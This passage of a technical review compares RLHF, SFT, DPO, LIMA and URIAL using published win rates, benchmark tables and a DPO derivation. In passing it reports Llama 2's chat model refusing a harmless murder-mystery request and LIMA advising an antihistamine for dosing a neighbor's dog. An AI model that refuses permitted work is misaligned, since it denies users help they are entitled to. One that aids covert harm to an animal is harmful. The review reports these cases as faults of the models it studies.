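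Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this in 2019, and it happened even though the simulated judges agreed with the majority of crowdworkers about as often as an individual crowdworker did. When the researchers instead generated the training comparisons with a single GPT-4 prompt, people preferred the resulting model's answers 50% of the time. The original simulation had included disagreement and random errors to imitate human labelers, and this noise probably weakened the reward model.

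PPO trained on human comparisons reached 55%, so human judges did see an improvement when the training data also came from people. But the crowdworkers who supplied the comparisons and those who judged the results came from the same small group. The trlX summaries are a stronger test in this respect, because OpenAI's labelers supplied the training comparisons and a different team's annotators judged the results.

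AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also seem to have liked long answers. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters and the PPO model's averaged 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but answers were limited to 300 tokens, so this must be a mistake.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list explaining each cause.

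Many people would find the longer answer more useful, but the same preference for length led crowdworkers to rank a 7B model slightly above ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related evaluation with simulated judges and no such limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and the PPO model's was 44%. Some of PPO's 11-point gain over SFT therefore probably comes from longer answers, and the headline win rates do not separate the effect of length from other improvements.

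### Results that do not fit

InstructGPT scored lower on academic tests after RLHF, but this did not happen to every model. In Anthropic's study, small models lost some ability after RLHF, but the 13B and 52B models scored higher than before on tests without examples in the prompt and about the same on tests with examples. The researchers call this an "alignment bonus".

Havrilla and colleagues suggest that the losses come mainly from SFT. They trained a second set of models on Anthropic's published conversations and tested them on six academic benchmarks. These are the average scores of the 6.9B models, worked out from their results:

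| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.7% |
| SFT | 33.5% |
| SFT, then PPO | 33.7% |
| PPO without SFT | 41.9% |

In this experiment, SFT caused the loss, and PPO neither increased nor reduced it. That conflicts with OpenAI's results for the 175B models, where ordinary PPO lowered the scores well below the SFT model's on two of four tests. Havrilla and colleagues report training only eight of the network's layers during PPO, which leaves much of the base model unchanged and may explain the difference. The size of the loss seems to depend on the data and settings at least as much as on whether a developer uses RLHF.

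The models trained without SFT also help show whether RLHF replaced it. PPO could raise the reward directly from the base model at 6B and 20B parameters, but not at smaller sizes. Anthropic had also applied RLHF to a 52B model without demonstrations. Large models can therefore sometimes skip SFT, but small ones seem to need it before reinforcement learning can work.

Chaudhari and colleagues note in their review that RLHF also tends to make a model's answers less varied. Touvron and colleagues measured this by giving each version of Llama 2 ten factual and ten creative prompts, drawing 25 answers to each, and checking how much the answers overlapped. On factual prompts, the RLHF models learned to give nearly the same answer every time, even at settings that normally make a model's output more random. On creative prompts, such as requests for poems, they kept much more of the SFT model's variety.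 Less variety can be an improvement, as when the question is about a capital city. Win rates don't measure variety, because judges see one answer from each model at a time.

### How large was the advantage?

For general instructions, the outside studies suggest that PPO beats SFT around 60% of the time. In their experiment with Anthropic's conversations, Havrilla and colleagues found that people preferred the PPO model to an SFT model of the same size at least 60% of the time, at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. AlpacaFarm compared PPO and SFT with the same opponent rather than with each other. PPO won 55.1% of the time and SFT 44.3%, which implies, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that PPO would beat SFT about 61% of the time.

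The advantage may have been smaller than 73% because both SFT baselines were stronger than InstructGPT's in one respect. The trlX baseline was trained to imitate the preferred answer from each of Anthropic's comparisons, so it had already learned from part of the same human feedback. AlpacaFarm's was trained on the same kind of instructions as those used for PPO. The models were also much smaller than InstructGPT's largest, and AlpacaFarm used far fewer comparisons. Either difference could have reduced the gain. In April 2024, Chaudhari and colleagues noted that nobody had yet comprehensively compared how RLHF and SFT change with scale.

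| Study | RLHF model | Compared with | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 52B | Professional writers | Crowdworkers | Preferred about 57% of the time |
| Touvron and colleagues | 70B | ChatGPT | People | 36% wins, 31.5% ties |
| Touvron and colleagues | 34B | Vicuna 33B, an SFT model with another base | People | Win rate over 75% |
| Havrilla and colleagues, summaries | 6B and 20B | SFT model of the same size | People | Win rate over 70% |
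| Havrilla and colleagues, conversations | 160M to 20B | SFT model of the same size, trained on preferred answers | People | Win rate of at least 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | 6.9B | Reddit users' summaries | GPT-3.5 | Win rate near 80% for the best model; PPO ahead of SFT at every length |
| Dubois and colleagues | 7B | text-davinci-003 | Crowdworkers | 55.1% for PPO, 44.3% for SFT |

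## Can supervised fine-tuning on better examples close the gap?

The supervised models that lost to RLHF in OpenAI's studies had learned from poor or unsuitable examples. The summarization baseline imitated Reddit users' own summaries, and many of the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT's SFT model were no longer than a sentence. If these examples held the models back, developers might have got most of RLHF's benefit by choosing better ones. The best-known evidence for this view is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which compared a large model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples with leading commercial assistants.

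### A thousand chosen examples

Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. The examples included 400 answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from a collection of academic language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 answers themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had roughly the tone of a helpful assistant.

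From Stack Exchange, the researchers took only the top answer to a question, and only if its score from users' votes was at least 10. They dropped answers that were under 1,200 characters or written in the first person. By the paper's figures, the 1,000 answers averaged about 685 tokens, far longer than most of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

Crowdworkers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They could choose either answer or declare a tie.

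| Compared with | Its base model | LIMA preferred or tied |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | PaLM | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic's own, 52B | 46% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 43% |

These percentages count ties in LIMA's favor. Crowdworkers strictly preferred GPT-4 to LIMA in 57% of cases and Claude to LIMA in 54%, so LIMA was clearly behind the best products of April 2023. But it did better overall than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO.

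Every assistant in the table had a different base model from LIMA's, so the results mix the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. LIMA might have beaten text-davinci-003 because fine-tuning on its examples worked better than RLHF, or because LLaMA 65B was a better starting point. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to apply RLHF to LLaMA 65B, ideally starting from LIMA, and they did not.

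*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* reports one comparison between models built on the same base, LLaMA 65B. LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and the other model on the 52,000 that Stanford had used for Alpaca. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA's answers. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but both models were trained with SFT, so the comparison doesn't show whether better examples can close the gap with reinforcement learning from human preferences.

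The test may also have favored LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts and some of the training prompts. Separate groups wrote the two sets, but the researchers acknowledge that contact between the groups led to some shared ideas. In the InstructGPT study, a similar overlap had favored the RLHF model. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, the researchers rated 45% of LIMA's answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a random sample of 50. These samples are too small to show whether the difference is real.

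### The style-only claim

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". They propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of consistent examples should be enough.

Their experiments with LLaMA 7B fit this. ChatGPT graded the models' answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no further gain. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogues, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

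Safety was harder to teach with so few examples. Only 13 training examples showed the model declining a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 out of 10 when the user had a malicious aim. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it. The researchers concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky random sample can produce a weak answer.

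Even if the hypothesis is correct and limits what either method can teach, RLHF might still be the better method. Somebody has to find out which style people want, and human comparisons could be a better way to do that than asking labelers to write in a style that seems helpful.

### Prompting without any training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) took the argument further by measuring, token by token, how much an assistant differs from its base model. The researchers had Llama 2's 7B chat model, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's chosen token.

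The base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were in words that set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Words that conveyed facts mostly matched. The researchers found much the same pattern in two assistants trained with SFT alone, so this analysis provides no evidence that RLHF changes a model more deeply than SFT does.

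The percentages understate the change because the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. A base model may never begin such an answer on its own, even though it continues one well. In an answer of 250 tokens, about 20 would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and a single one of these can determine whether the model helps or refuses.

Lin and colleagues therefore tried using a prompt to start the model on that path. Their method, URIAL, leaves the model unchanged and puts about 1,000 tokens before each request. These contain general instructions and three sample exchanges in which a polite assistant answers with detailed lists. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average ratings.

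| Base model | Bare prompt | URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF), 4.46 (SFT) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Unlike the LIMA study, Lin and colleagues' study compares an RLHF model with an alternative, URIAL, built on the same base model. The RLHF model did better at 7B and slightly worse at 70B. On a sample of 100 prompts, human judges rated the two 70B versions equal 75% of the time, preferred URIAL 16.5% of the time and preferred the RLHF model 8.4% of the time. In 2022, by contrast, labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning matters less when the base model is strong.

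Part of URIAL's lead at 70B comes from Llama 2's excessive caution. When asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, the chat model refused to promote harmful activities and suggested a scavenger hunt. Such caution counts against the way Meta applied RLHF, but a different set of comparisons might have prevented it. The open models, including those with URIAL, were also weak at coding and mathematics. Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need fine-tuning and do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for it.

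### What the judges missed

Most of this evidence comes from asking people or language models to pick the better answer. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) show in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such judgements can be badly misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

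On tests with definite answers, most of that success disappeared. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations did not help on this or the other benchmarks, but using a larger base model did.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. One imitator explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms in a confident, well-organized list in which every point was wrong. A crowdworker without a background in the subject could easily have preferred that answer.

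LIMA's win rates could have the same weakness, since its judges were also crowdworkers, and so could RLHF's, which rest on the same kind of judgement. Gudibande and colleagues agree with the LIMA researchers that most ability comes from pretraining. They mainly object to the belief that imitation had made open models as good as ChatGPT. They did not test whether RLHF would have closed the gap, but they mention that it might have improved their results.

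They also repeat a warning about demonstrations that contain facts the model does not know. To reduce its loss on such an example, the model has to produce a specific claim it has no grounds for, so it may learn to guess. Better writers can make this problem worse because they know more than the model does.

### Style needs few examples, reasoning needs many

The style-only claim runs into more direct trouble on mathematics. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on growing numbers of task examples and measured their accuracy. The results roughly followed a power law:

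accuracy ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

Here *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/*b*). With *b* at 10, for instance, the factor is about 1.07. (The rule must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.)

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors barely fell after the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands. This helps explain why Zhou and colleagues, who measured how helpful the answers to general questions seemed, saw no benefit from more data.

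In one test, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of new problems, and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. GPT-4o, judging with the same instructions that the LIMA study used, nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. It favored chatty explanations over correct solutions. Its preferences did match accuracy on questions that take several steps of fact-finding, so the problem depends on the task.

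*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction. With only the superficial part of what fine-tuning teaches, a base model did as well as a fully trained one on safety and toxicity, but worse on mathematics and on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Researchers were still trying to make the hypothesis precise in 2026, when *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* restated it in terms of task complexity.

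This is evidence against the idea that a thousand good examples are enough for everything. It isn't evidence for RLHF, because Raghavendra and colleagues improved reasoning through SFT on more examples of the right kind.

### Examples written by RLHF models

Many successful SFT datasets are also problematic as evidence because a model trained with RLHF wrote the answers. These include the Alpaca and Vicuna data and the conversations that Gudibande and colleagues used.

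A model fine-tuned on answers from an RLHF model can learn what labelers preferred without its developer collecting a single comparison. The SFT loss is lowest when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the RLHF model does, and those probabilities already reflect the reward. In practice the copy is imperfect, but Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models learned to decline offensive requests and often use lists, as ChatGPT does.

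A strong result from such a dataset therefore shows that SFT can cheaply pass on the effects of preference tuning, but it doesn't show that developers could have skipped preference tuning.

URIAL has a milder form of the problem. Lin and colleagues noticed that people liked the structure and politeness of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and rewrote their three examples to match. They suspected that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from its reward model. With plainer examples and no general instructions, Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 instead of 4.33. Some of that difference comes from knowing what a good answer looks like, which the researchers had learned partly from models trained with RLHF.

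LIMA is the cleanest case because people wrote its examples, but human judgement also helped to choose them. Stack Exchange users had voted on 400 of the answers, and the researchers picked the creative writing from Reddit's most upvoted posts. LIMA therefore used many people's opinions about which answers were better, although it had no reward model. In this respect it resembles FeedME, OpenAI's method of imitating only top-rated answers.

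### Which stage sets a model's values?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that SFT usually had more influence than preference tuning on how a model answers contested questions, even though preference tuning is supposed to bring a model closer to what people value. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at regular points in training asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

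In one study, Llama 3 3B was fine-tuned on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

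The researchers then trained the models on two popular sets of comparisons, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which fits most of their figures. But after training on one of the sets, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. These increases are smaller than the largest change from SFT, but too large to call minimal.

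The researchers think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in these sets express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, they generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO still had almost no effect, which they attribute to the KL penalty. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

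Preference tuning can change a model's expressed values if the comparisons differ in values and the training settings allow it. With ordinary preference data, the SFT examples affect those values more than most developers probably intend, because developers choose datasets such as Alpaca to teach instruction-following. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 forum post by Josh Engels and others, "SFT drives Gemini's safety properties", as reporting a similar pattern for safety in Google's models.

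These results have the same confound as the imitation studies, because models trained with RLHF wrote the answers in both SFT datasets. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat models became neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers. Part of the apparent effect of SFT may therefore come from OpenAI's earlier preference tuning, passed on through the answers used as training data.

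### Reinforcement learning from the same examples

If good demonstrations are available, imitating them token by token is not the only way to use them. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, use them as a source of reward. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a separate network turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is the similarity between that embedding and the embedding of the example answer:

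*r* = E(*y*) · E(*y*\*) / ( ‖E(*y*)‖ ‖E(*y*\*)‖ )

Here *y* is the model's answer, *y*\* is the example and E is the embedding. This quantity, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. An answer worded quite differently from the example can still earn a high reward if its content is close. The method needs no human comparisons.

Wang and colleagues, who work at Inflection AI, tested it with 100,000 examples from each of two datasets. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of open-ended instruction-following, a 7B Qwen model had a win rate of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after SFT followed by RLSR. These are some of the same model's scores on standard tests with the other dataset:

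| Test | Base model | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval) | 56.7 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics | 25.0 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 52.2 |

SFT did better than RLSR at coding, but it reduced the base model's mathematical ability and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, while RLSR preserved both. Adding RLSR after SFT did not restore the mathematics score.

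The comparison is unusually direct because both methods used the same examples, but the SFT baseline may have been tuned less carefully. The researchers adjusted the reinforcement learning rate for each family of models, but used one rate, 10 to 30 times higher, for every SFT run. A lower rate might have prevented some of the losses. RLSR also needs more computing. If its advantage holds against a better-tuned baseline, that would mean SFT misses some of the value of good demonstrations, and that training on a model's own answers can recover part of it without preference data.

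### What better examples can replace

For everyday requests to a strong base model, good examples can produce much of the improvement that people credited to RLHF. The LIMA and URIAL results make it hard to argue that a pleasant, well-organized assistant requires PPO. The early comparisons probably exaggerated RLHF's advantage by using poor demonstrations. These studies can't show by how much, because none adds preference tuning to a model already trained on the best available examples.

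Good examples can replace the reward model, but somebody still has to judge which answers are good, whether by voting on a forum, rating a model's output or studying a product that people like. Collecting such examples is also slow, and Zhou and colleagues name the effort this takes as the main limitation of their approach.

Examples are least likely to replace preference tuning when a developer needs to fix particular faults. A set of good answers doesn't include a given model's mistakes, such as LIMA's advice about the dog, and a developer can't write a demonstration for every possible prompt. Meta's Llama 2 team also found that the quality of demonstrations mattered more than their quantity, but still put most of its labeling effort into comparisons.

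## Does the advantage come from human comparisons or from reinforcement learning?

Most of the advantage over SFT seems to come from the human comparisons, and developers can get much of it without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually adds a further, smaller gain that depends heavily on the task and on careful tuning.

OpenAI's early studies could not separate the two because their RLHF models differed from the SFT baselines in three ways at once. The RLHF models learned from comparisons, trained against bad answers as well as towards good ones, and trained on fresh answers they had just written themselves, which researchers call on-policy data. Other methods leave out one or more of these ingredients:

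| Method | Learns from comparisons | Trains against bad answers | Trains on fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | No | No | No |
| SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | Yes | No | No |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-*n* uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers, without changing the model that writes them. Any improvement must therefore come from the reward model's ability to recognize good answers and from the extra computation used to generate and score them.

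Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured how much selecting among an SFT model's answers can improve its scores. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from Tülu 2 13B, an open model trained only with SFT, and used different reward models to select one. On the benchmarks that require a written answer, the SFT model averaged about 51 points. Selection with a 13B reward model raised the average to 56.9, and selection with a 70B one raised it to 61.1. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, which contains about 61,000 comparisons made by language models instead of people.

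The method takes a lot of computation to use, and it can only find answers that the model already writes fairly often. If one answer in 100 is excellent, a sample of 16 contains at least one 15% of the time, and a sample of 128 does 72% of the time. In tests on dialogue, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers.

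Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring answers, so the extra computation happens during training instead of use. This can lose some of the benefit, as in AlpacaFarm, where rejection sampling did worse than best-of-1024.

A simpler method is to train a model to imitate the preferred answer in each existing comparison. This had already failed in AlpacaFarm, and when Rafailov and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, they found no significant improvement over ordinary SFT. In both cases the preferred answer had to beat only one other. If a model's answers are ranked from worst to best, the better of two random answers is on average at the 67th percentile and the best of 16 at the 94th. Comparisons seem to do little good when a developer uses them only as a weak filter for demonstrations.

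### How DPO works

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses both answers in every comparison and needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers. They derived it from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. The ideal model for that objective, π\*, reweights the SFT model's answers by their rewards:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_SFT(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

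*Z*(*x*) is the sum of π_SFT · e^(*r*/β) over all answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the SFT model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2, and the rewards are 0 and 2. With β at 1, A's weight stays at 0.8, while B's becomes 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives the probabilities in the table. With β at 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the SFT model is weaker, and B's weight becomes 0.2 × e⁴ = 10.9.

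| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best probability, β = 1 | Best probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

To see why π\* is the best model, take logarithms of its formula and solve for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β · log[ π\*(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*) ] + β · log *Z*(*x*)

Putting this into the objective, where the KL penalty is β · log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*) ], turns it into

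β · log *Z*(*x*) − β · average of log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*) ]

Training cannot change *Z*, which depends only on the SFT model and the rewards. The average is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

The formula for the reward also makes DPO possible, because the difference between two rewards can be calculated from the starting and final probabilities. In the example with β at 1, B's log ratio is log(0.65/0.2) = 1.18 and A's is log(0.35/0.8) = −0.83. They differ by about 2, which matches the difference between the two rewards. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference, so the term with *Z*, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels out.

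Rafailov and colleagues therefore took the usual loss for a reward model and replaced the reward with a score computed from the language model's own probabilities:

*s*(*y*) = β · log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*) ]

DPO loss = −log σ( *s*(preferred) − *s*(rejected) )

Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The worse the model currently ranks the pair, the larger the update. The update's weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when both scores are zero, and 0.12 once the preferred answer scores two points higher. Without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

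### What training against bad answers adds

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and with imitation of the preferred answers, starting each from the same 6B SFT model trained on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Imitating the preferred answers did no better than SFT. DPO used the same comparisons, and its training generated no new answers, so its advantage over imitation must come from using the rejected answers too.

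*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov and colleagues, became the standard argument that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's by 58% to 42%, but the PPO model may have been a weak baseline. In the same human study, its summaries beat the SFT model's only 57% of the time, whereas Havrilla and colleagues had reported more than 70% for a PPO model of similar size. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model that others had published but could not get it to outperform an untuned base model. They compared DPO with best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

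SFT copies mediocre demonstrations along with excellent ones, while a method that makes mediocre answers less probable can concentrate on the excellent ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) calls both training against bad answers and training on answers newly sampled from the model "mode-seeking", meaning that they concentrate probability on the best answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data.

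### The many variants of DPO

Many variants of DPO followed, such as IPO, SimPO, ORPO and ASFT, and their inventors often claimed improvements over DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and seven of these variants with the same data and the same search for good settings, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method.

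On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the eighth, ASFT, had 87.2%. The SFT model they started from had 35.6%. GPT-4o judged 500 summaries from each model, which gives a standard error of a little over one point, so most of the differences among the seven could be due to chance.

Tuning mattered far more than the choice of method. ORPO and ASFT originally had no parameter β, which is the same as fixing it at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and searched for a good value, ASFT's win rate on summaries rose by 43 points and ORPO's by 7. A researcher who compared a well-tuned new method with untuned ASFT would have reported a large improvement. Musgrave and colleagues had found the same problem in metric learning.

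One real difference did remain on harder tasks. These are win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as judge, after training on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Compares the two answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | No | 2.6% |
| DPO | Yes | 19.0% |
| IPO | Yes | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Yes | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Yes | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | No | 17.3% |
| NCA | No | 15.1% |
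| Cal-DPO | No | 15.2% |
| ASFT | No | 13.5% |

The better group uses losses that depend on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. The other methods push the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this wastes some of the model's capacity. The better group also did better with Mistral 7B, but there was no clear difference with a 3B model.

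All eight methods gained at least 10 points over SFT, while the best and worst were 8 points apart. Moving from SFT to preference tuning therefore seems to matter more than choosing among the later variants, most of whose claimed advantages disappeared under equal tuning. However, the SFT baseline was not trained on UltraFeedback, so the gain over SFT includes the benefit of extra data.

ORPO and ASFT were designed to replace the separate SFT stage, but both worked better when SFT came first. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test with a correction for length, adding SFT raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%. Running SFT on just 5–10% of a collection of about 208,000 conversations gave at least 95% of the full benefit.

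### PPO against DPO

In 2024, two groups tested PPO against DPO more carefully and found that PPO did better. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B with each method on Anthropic's published comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the answers. PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of the time.

But both methods were far ahead of SFT. DPO beat the SFT model 53% of the time and lost 16%, while PPO won 58% and lost 13%. Leaving out ties, DPO won 77% of its comparisons and PPO won 82%. In this experiment, DPO achieved nearly all of PPO's advantage over SFT without reinforcement learning.

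Xu and colleagues found much larger differences in programming, where test cases replaced human judgement. Their 34B model had five attempts at each introductory problem in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. It solved 38.6% of them after SFT, 44.4% after PPO, and 34.2% after an iterative version of DPO that trained on the model's own answers. On CodeContests, a harder set, PPO raised the score from 15.2% to 22.4%, and ordinary DPO reduced it to zero. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless code, so its score looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of DPO.

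These results required considerable tuning of PPO. With its initial settings, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the SFT model's rate. Rescaling the learning signal, using a much larger batch size and gradually updating the reference model for the KL penalty raised this to 44.4%. A comparison using PPO's initial settings would have put DPO 16 points ahead of PPO, and SFT ahead of both.

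In a broader study, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on the same five sets of comparisons. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a website) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange (votes on a forum) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
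| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (language models) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (language models) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of comparisons mattered much more. DPO's scores varied by more than six points depending on which comparisons it was trained on, and training on Chatbot Arena votes made the model worse than the SFT model, mainly on safety. With the best data, DPO achieved about four-fifths of PPO's improvement. Ivison and colleagues therefore rank the quality of the comparisons as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts used for PPO.

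Some individual effects were larger than the average. PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO at coding and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. PPO models more often worked through mathematical problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

Replacing the 13B reward model with the 70B one raised the best-of-16 average by about four points, but it raised the PPO model's overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. The two averages cover different benchmarks. Still, PPO seems to have captured only part of the larger reward model's advantage.

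PPO can also learn from prompts for which nobody has compared answers. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with a 70B reward model on practice questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy on new problems rose from 46% to 62%. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture brought no overall benefit.

The best comparisons in this study came from UltraFeedback's language-model judges rather than from people. The judges scored answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which Ivison and colleagues think helped. The result supports learning from comparisons more strongly than it supports paying people to make them. It doesn't show that human judgement was unnecessary, because developers had often used preference tuning to train the kind of model that now acts as a judge.

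### Fresh answers or a fixed set

PPO differs from DPO in its algorithm as well as in its use of fresh answers, so these studies cannot show which difference produced PPO's lead. Xu and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when training on a fixed set of answers. Suppose the SFT model writes answers A and B equally often and never writes C, and people prefer A to B. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the model stops writing B, so a model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the data perfectly, although nobody has judged C. PPO would avoid this result because the KL penalty would be prohibitive as soon as the model began to write C.

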